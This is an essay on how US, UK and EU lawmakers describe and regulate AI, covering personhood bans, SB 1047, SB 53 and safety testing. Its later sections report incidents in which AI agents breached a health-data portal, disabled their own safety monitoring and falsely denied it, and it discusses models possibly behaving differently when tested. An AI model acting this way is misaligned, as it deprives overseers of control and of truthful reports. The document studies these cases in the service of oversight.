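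New Mexico's HB 60 shows what can go wrong when legislators overlook this difference. The bill defines AI as technology that can generate "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations", a definition that includes chatbots. It also requires disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and of the "factors in the data" used to produce outputs. A lender with a credit-scoring system can list income, debts and missed payments, and often say how much each one counted. The developer of a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet can't name everyone who owns the text, and the text isn't organized into factors such as income. The developer might disclose only that the model learned from web pages and books, which would be useless to a rejected applicant.

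Wang and colleagues found the reverse mismatch in New York's bill A6453-B. Its definition refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", the typical outputs of task-specific tools, but its provisions on the theft of model weights clearly target generative models. This mismatch probably causes fewer problems, because a developer that has told a copyright court its model only predicts the next word would struggle to argue that the model makes no predictions.

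The mismatch also affects testing. Developers of a task-specific system can set aside some past cases, compare the system's predictions with what happened and report how often it was right. This test measures the same thing as the training objective. The equivalent test for a language model is its loss on text it has never seen, but people use chatbots for tasks other than predicting text. A law that only requires developers to evaluate their system for accuracy therefore leaves open which tasks they should test, and with which prompts and tools.

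Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should normally target uses and consequences. They would allow rules based on technical features only if rules that ignore the technology are impractical, the technology poses a severe and plausible risk, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They point to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. A law limited to models trained by next-token prediction would similarly give developers a reason to use a different training objective.

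This is a good argument against relying on a technical label alone, but some of the paper's criticism applies less to Europe. Wang and colleagues warn that a compute threshold could catch harmless climate models, but the EU's threshold applies only to models that are already general-purpose. Rules about uses also don't address problems that exist before anyone chooses a use for a model, such as when its weights contain a novel or a patient's medical history.

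### Laws that deny personhood

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, which is why they can own property and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic personality" for robots, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that later reports and declarations have warned against treating AI as human. No court has recognised an AI system as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot a citizen, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes this as a likely publicity stunt.

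Legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho passed the first such law, which denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared rights for animals. She cited an orangutan brought to Florida and a planned robot brothel in Texas as examples, but acknowledged that nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho. She had to replace her first draft because it denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings.

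Utah's 2024 law forbids courts, agencies and the legislature from recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including artificial intelligence, land, weather and astronomical objects. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, objected to environmentalists using personhood "as a weapon". At the time, campaigners wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reported that the sponsor in North Dakota feared that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out legislatures.

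Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI itself. Tennessee's sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Their original bill also defined "life" and "natural person". The Senate replaced it with a shorter text that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The House approved the bill 93 to 2, and it became law in April 2026.

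Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, argued that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) records no action after the bill joined the Senate's list of pending business on 21 April, and it was not among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers counted in September.

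Politicians from both parties have taken up the idea. In Kentucky, Democrat Adrielle Camuel plans a bill under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

#### Ohio and Missouri

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and prohibit considering them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Missouri's bill contains nearly the same declaration, and its 2025 predecessor already used the same phrase about traits of living beings. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all these bills, reports near-verbatim copying and coordination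 between states.

Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of the Ohio bill, gave Evans two reasons for it in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). His religious reason was that only humans are made in the image of God, and that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. He also said that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

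None of the reasons these sponsors gave depends on how language models work. Claggett's donkey example would lead to the same conclusion whatever abilities an AI system showed. Maynard's comparison with a hammer is about who made the system and would apply equally to a simulated human brain.

The Ohio bill does describe the mechanism, but extremely broadly. It defines AI as software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces outputs through "data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic, or other computational methods". Cory Scott, a cybersecurity expert at Cleveland State University, told Evans that this would cover spellcheckers and GPS navigation. The breadth hardly affects the declaration that AI is not sentient, since a spellchecker is not sentient either, but it does affect the bill's duties, which would require owners to supervise such software and report serious accidents.

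The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's creators did not specifically program. Its drafters evidently knew that AI systems can behave this way, but none of the bill's other provisions use the term or rely on the idea.

| Law or bill | Not conscious | Not a legal person | Who is responsible for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, in force since 2022 | No provision | Yes | No provision |
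| North Dakota, enacted in 2023 | No provision | Only a general definition of "person" | No provision |
| Utah, enacted in 2024 | No provision | Yes | No provision |
| Tennessee, enacted in 2026 | No provision | Excluded from "person" in the state's code | No provision |
| Missouri's bill, not enacted | Yes | Yes | Deployer or user; also the developer if there is a defect |
| Ohio's bill, in a House committee in August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Owner or user; also the developer if there is a defect |

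AI Frontiers counts North Dakota's law as a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill.

### Three claims that do not depend on each other

The Missouri and Ohio bills combine three claims: that an AI system is not conscious, that it is not a legal person, and that the people who make or use it are responsible for the harm it causes. Legislators tend to present these claims together, but each can be true without the others.

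An entity can be conscious or a legal person without being both. A company, for example, is a legal person but is not conscious. A dog is conscious on most views but is not generally a legal person, although Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, notes that Utah treats pets somewhat like persons so that money left for their care reaches them.

Neither consciousness nor legal personhood determines who pays for harm. A hammer and a car are both unconscious and have no legal rights, but the car's manufacturer may be liable if the brakes fail, while the hammer's manufacturer is not liable if someone uses it in an assault. Making someone else pay for damage also doesn't show that whatever caused it lacks a mind or rights. Many American states make parents pay for deliberate damage by their children, who are conscious and are legal persons.

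A legislature that wants to keep humans liable therefore has to write liability rules, and the four enacted laws contain none. California wrote such a rule when it barred companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, and its law does not mention consciousness or personhood.

The Ohio bill may not achieve what Claggett wants. It makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, including harm from misuse. If Adam Raine's parents had sued under this text, they could have called OpenAI the owner, because the bill defines an owner to include anyone who creates or operates a system. OpenAI, which blamed Adam's "misuse" for his death, could have replied that he was the user who directed the AI. The bill does not settle which of them is responsible, although the parents could still try to prove a design defect.

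Under another, more useful clause, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse its owner or developer, and owners would have to demonstrate adequate safety features. Whether those features are adequate depends on what the system does, which tests can help to establish.

### Should a statute settle these questions?

The best argument for banning AI personhood is that a court could otherwise create it. American judges develop much of the law through their rulings, but a decision to give machines rights arguably belongs to elected representatives. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, call the ban necessary. Personhood could also let a company make a risky AI system liable for the damage it causes, without giving it enough assets to pay. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, concedes that an AI system with property rights might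 accumulate power, and that a company could copy its systems to create huge numbers of "persons" with a right to vote.

The opposing argument is also partly about liability. If an autonomous AI agent harms someone and no human was careless, the victim may have nobody to sue. An agent that owned property could pay compensation, and might obey the law to avoid losing its money or computing power. AI Frontiers notes that a company can respond to such incentives without being conscious. But the people who run a company fear prison and lawsuits, and nobody has yet shown that an AI agent would respond to a fine in the same way. Strict liability for the company behind the agent would compensate the victim whether or not the agent responds to fines, so the case for AI personhood is still weak. However, researchers could test how agents respond, which is a reason not to forbid every form of AI personhood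 permanently.

Legislatures do not normally grant personhood on the basis of a capability test. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Liebman considers personhood a concept through which people conduct political and ethical disputes. That makes it a fairly natural subject for legislation, even if one disagrees with a particular legislature's choice.

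Legislators cannot make a system conscious or unconscious by passing a law. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. None of the bills he examined has an expiry date or requires a scientific review, and he proposes adding one or the other.

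Ohio's declaration is hard to justify even as a legal fiction. A defender could say that the law often treats something as true for its own purposes, and that the declaration only covers "the laws of this state". But the rules on marriage, property and liability would work equally well without it, so its main practical effect would be to direct future judges to ignore evidence. Rost does exaggerate when he writes that such laws close the question permanently, because legislators can repeal them by an ordinary vote.

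Rost recommends the British approach to animal sentience, in which a standing committee advises Parliament. The British law lists the animals it covers, including octopuses and crabs, but ministers can extend the list by regulation as evidence changes. This is a better model than a permanent declaration or no rule.

The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's ban as unconstitutional, arguing that the legislature had taken over the courts' role. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 as one it could not properly decide, so the constitutional question remains open.

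Some sponsors also hope to protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* expresses doubt that a declaration of non-personhood would change how a child experiences a conversation. In October 2026, New York took a more direct approach with a law described in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It bars developers from designing chatbots for minors that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, and an inspector can test for both behaviors without a theory of consciousness.

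## Hearings and safety laws: from describing the mechanism to testing behaviour

Like New York's rules for children's chatbots, laws on the most advanced models depend on tests, but they deal with larger harms, such as an attack on a power grid or help with building a biological weapon. Most of these harms have never happened, so legislators had to rely on what experts and companies told them about the technology. Some witnesses and lobbyists argued that models are only mathematics or statistics, so rules against catastrophes are unwarranted. Others used a similar description to call for rules on present harms and on what companies claim about their products. A third group thought people could learn too little about a model's behaviour from its mechanism, and wanted developers to test their models.

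### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush version of what they said. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, his written evidence, described current models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work like a phone's autocomplete, but on a much larger and more complex scale.

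Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, also wanted a safety review before wide release. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The autocomplete comparison supports none of these proposals over the others, because it doesn't describe what a model can do. Licensing might have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors, as investors in start-ups soon objected.

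### The claim that the "black box" was solved

Engineers call a system a black box if they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and a House of Lords committee that AI models no longer had this problem. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often mention the problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page written by people who want much stricter control of AI, reproduces the passage.

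The firm wanted Britain to support open-source AI. The surviving extracts of a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* argue that academics cannot afford to build such models, and that "overbearing regulations" could let China take the lead from the West. The black box claim supported this case. Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it matters whether people can find dangerous abilities by examining the weights. If experts could read a model's reasoning from its weights, regulators would have less need for tests, and publication would help outsiders check the model.

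Researchers who study how models work internally rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". OpenAI's Leo Gao later called it quite accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to the president, called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had made the same claim at a Senate forum, withdrew it when pressed. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, complains that Casado still had the letter pinned months later. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that no correction to either government was known.

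The inner workings of language models were not completely hidden either. Many chatbots at the time answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce recorded which parts of a small Llama model were active when it gave this answer, and had another model summarise in English what usually activated them. Some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed activity in the parts associated with dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

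The researchers succeeded, but they started from a mistake that everyone could see, and a regulator worried about an unknown ability has no such mistake to trace to its cause. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the field with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant.

There is little sign that the claim changed policy. President Biden received the letter a few days after issuing his executive order on AI, and he kept the order in force until he left office. In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that Britain's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). This was partly what a16z wanted, but the committee had heard many witnesses, and it also warned of a "real and growing" risk that large companies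 would capture their regulators. The claim could plausibly have influenced the committee, but nobody has documented that it did.

### SB 1047 and the "math" argument

California came closest to enacting an early safety law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms and created a state body to oversee them. After amendments, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could lead to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or damage above $500 million, and if so, reduce the risk.

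Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, had already given the bill's opponents a slogan in March 2024, when he wrote, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" (quoted in Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*). The year before, he had called the regulation of "AI (math)" the foundation of a new totalitarianism. He wanted companies to develop AI without restrictions.

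A milder version came up on 18 June 2024, when an Assembly committee considered the bill. A witness from a San Diego company that forecasts the weather for farmers and wineries said that some people call this work linear algebra or artificial intelligence, "but I call it math" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024; the transcript does not name the witness). The witness admitted that it would not cover the company's model, but feared that the bill's costs would reach small firms that build on larger models, and wanted the state to outlaw harmful uses of AI instead. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself", and KQED quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng making much the same objection.

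A day later a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), in which Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, called AI models "no different than databases" and "neutral pieces of technology". He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at people who misuse models. The comparison with databases is awkward for AI developers, who deny in copyright and data protection disputes that their models store records. It is also inaccurate, because nobody can list what a language model can do in the way a database operator can list what the database contains.

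Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the slogan that November. He pointed out that a brain also adds up signals, and that by Andreessen's reasoning nobody had reason to fear Hitler, because "the whole universe is math". The reply is sound, because if being mathematical exempted something from regulation, a bank's lending formula and a pacemaker's software would be exempt too.

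#### The argument behind the slogan

A more serious argument is that rules against a mathematical method are hard to enforce, because anybody can copy the method, and that they burden honest users more than criminals. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) lists "attempting to regulate math" among policies that have always failed, alongside adding backdoors to phones and cryptography. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, and opponents printed the code in books and shipped them abroad.

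Casado would therefore keep existing law until researchers identify a "marginal risk", meaning a kind of risk that existing computer systems don't pose. As evidence of false alarms, he cites GPT-2, which many people in 2019 considered too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models had since been used for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security. He also found no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election.

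The comparison with encryption works for published weights, which anyone can copy, but it is much weaker for training. An encryption algorithm fits on a few pages, whereas SB 1047 concerned training runs that cost more than $100 million, which only a few companies can afford. Casado's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to the bill than he suggests, because safety tests are one of the main ways to find out whether a new model adds any risk.

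#### What a16z argued in its formal letter

In its official 14-page letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the bill was vague, burdened start-ups, interfered with interstate commerce and duplicated laws against weapons and cyberattacks. The firm did not mention the regulation of mathematics in the letter. OpenAI had similarly begun its defence in *Walters* with a broad claim about probabilistic output and later relied mainly on ordinary legal arguments.

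Some of the letter's objections were good. Developers would have had to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and the firm predicted that lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable danger, making the documents less informative. It also noted that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply.

One objection misapplied a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which the bill set for further training of a model it already covered. To show how many models the bill would soon cover, the letter counted at least three existing models whose total training exceeded that figure. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's own count, well below the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶.

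### Statistics as a reason to regulate

Someone can regard language models as mere statistics and still want more regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that models mimic language and make no moral choices, and that the black box "is about statistics, not ethics". It criticises AI companies for the myths they tell about their products. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude data from an invented drug trial and told it to "act boldly in service of your values". The article argues that a model in such a scenario produces language to fit it, as it would if asked for a story.

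On this view, a company that publicises its model's apparent courage or cunning is also advertising the model's power. Legislators who accept the story may focus on imagined rebellions and neglect deceptive marketing, discrimination and unsafe products. These harms have identifiable victims, and addressing them doesn't require forecasting what future models will do. Consumer law already provides ways to deal with many of them.

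Representative Zoe Lofgren had similar priorities, although her objections did not depend on how models work. In a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she criticised SB 1047 for focusing on hypothetical catastrophes and neglecting demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination.

In September 2025 a Senate subcommittee heard from parents who had experienced such harm. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, who had sued over their sons' deaths, described what the chatbots had written to the boys. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o from the market. The months of messages he described were evidence of behaviour, and they were relevant whether or not the senators knew how the model produced them.

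A model's conduct in a test matters even if the model is only continuing a story, because a model with access to an email account can send an email as part of that story. If the email accuses a real company of fraud, it affects the company and the people who receive it, whether or not the model has values. The wording of the test also matters, because a model that misbehaves only when told to act boldly is less worrying than one that misbehaves during routine work.

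### Why the bill's supporters wanted tests

In his opening statement in June 2024, Wiener asked for "basic safety evaluation" before training and again before release, to find out whether a model posed a concrete risk. He did not explain how language models work. He had brought Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to answer technical questions.

Ari Kagan of the Economic Security Project told the committee that current models did not pose the risks the bill addressed but that the next generation might. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, with disastrous results for privacy. He considered the bill feasible because the largest developers had promised similar tests at an international meeting in Seoul the month before. He still wanted a law because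 nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure for profit they would face.

People who disagree about what a language model is can still agree to test it. If Casado is right that new models add little risk, tests should usually find little and the developer loses only the cost of running them, but if Kagan is right, the tests may give a warning before the harm occurs. The training objective alone cannot show how risky a model is, because systems with the same objective behave very differently.

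The case for testing is weaker before training, because a developer can estimate a planned model's abilities from smaller models but cannot test abilities that do not exist yet. The weather company's witness reasonably said that developers cannot be required to predict every future harm. Wiener replied to this kind of criticism that the bill required developers to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

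Events in 2025 supported his doubts about voluntary promises. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. It appeared to publish a longer report only in late June, months after releasing the full version, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Critics said the delay seemed to break pledges Google made in 2023. Meta's document for Llama 4 also drew criticism for being brief.

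### The veto

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, so the slogan about mathematics did not persuade most legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention mathematics or describe how models work. In it, Newsom disagreed with people who see "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

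Newsom's main question was whether rules should depend on the cost and computation of training or on "the system's actual risks". He feared that a law limited to the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science".

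This is largely an argument for judging systems by their behaviour. It is only partly right as a criticism of SB 1047. The bill used computation to decide which developers had to test their models, but the tests themselves were about risk. The threshold would still have missed smaller models, which was a real gap.

Midha had also criticised the threshold, comparing the computation used in training with the steel used to make a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do. Midha expected more efficient methods to let models match the abilities of a 10²⁶ model with far less computation. That would help small developers stay below the threshold, but Midha concluded that the threshold would soon catch many of them. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, then after two years a developer could reach the level of today's 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵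 operations, and the bill would not apply to it. Cheaper chips would bring more developers above 10²⁶, but the bill also required a training cost of $100 million.

The venture capital firm a16z may have influenced Newsom's veto. His letter shares the firm's objection to thresholds and its preference for looking at how people use AI, but Ng and others made similar points, and the letter does not credit anyone with them. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes Casado saying that December that a venture capitalist should not drive the conversation on regulation, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". His claim was about the public debate. Senator Wiener's office complained that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers.

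### What became law

The governor's influence on the next bill is much better documented. Newsom had set up a working group on frontier models (the most advanced ones), and Wiener used parts of its report in SB 53. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode testified that the latest amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025, transcript).

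Those amendments limited the most detailed duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations, and made companies' reports on internally used models confidential. A representative of Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed it unless amended, but thanked Wiener for his work. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

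SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

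New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the Californian law. The European Union instead published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

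| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Assessing models | By the developer's own published framework | Much as in California | Tests for four named risks, normally with outside evaluators |
| Publishing | Framework and summaries of assessments | Framework and summaries of assessments | Full documents go to the EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary |
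| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under each of these schemes, computation helps determine which models are covered, and those models are then assessed by what they do. None exempts developers on the grounds that their models only predict text.

The Californian law relies heavily on developers' own standards, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. At the hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked whether "nefarious" people would follow the law at all. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed to the protection for employees who report dangers, which also applies at smaller developers. Wiener described the bill as "light touch" and noted that companies could leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

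Congress has passed no comparable law. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi writes that a 2025 House hearing entitled "Authoritarians and Algorithms" was mostly about competition between democracies and authoritarian states, although some members asked excellent questions about advanced AI.

Britain still relied on voluntary cooperation in 2026. In a House of Lords debate in January, one speaker praised the country's AI Safety Institute for testing models before and after release without stunting innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for a general AI law and criticised the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Without such a law, a public institute can still find dangerous behaviour, but it depends on developers for access and cannot make them fix what it finds.

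### The incidents of 2026

Real cases soon tested the new duties. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of this only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

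The deadlines in the table probably did not apply, though a delay of about three months would have far exceeded all of them. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which involve death, bodily injury or some connection with catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects does not obviously qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 would not have required either of them to tell Australia. Definitions written for catastrophes can exclude smaller incidents that show how an agent behaves, and regulators most need to know about those incidents if they want to act before a catastrophe.

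Two further cases come closer to the legal definition. On 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing this. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

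Under SB 53, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring outside a test is a critical safety incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The false denial may meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on why the agent made it, which OpenAI could not explain. The duty to report therefore depends on the judgment of OpenAI, which has an interest in the benign interpretation.

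These cases also weaken Midha's proposal to target only malicious users. An employee who gives an agent a routine instruction has not misused it, so a law against misuse would hold nobody responsible. The cases are less of a problem for Casado, who could reply that none of them caused a catastrophe. But an agent that disables monitoring without being asked is a fairly good example of what Casado called marginal risk, since ordinary software does not do this.

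### METR's review

Testing has limits of its own, as METR found when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess, in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that this was correct. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and relatively little to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so this reassurance will not last as models improve.

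METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. As with the extraction attacks in data protection cases, a clean test record cannot rule out rare failures. An agent that completes 10,000 test tasks without misbehaving could still misbehave in about three of every 10,000 tasks, or 300 times a day at a company that runs a million tasks a day. Even this calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. The second assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

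Incident reports can fill some of this gap because they come from actual use, but only if the developer notices the incidents. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets companies make similar omissions to protect trade secrets or security, so summaries published under it may lack evidence that would change a reader's mind. The European code handles this better by giving the AI Office the full documents, although the office needs staff who can judge them as well as METR did.
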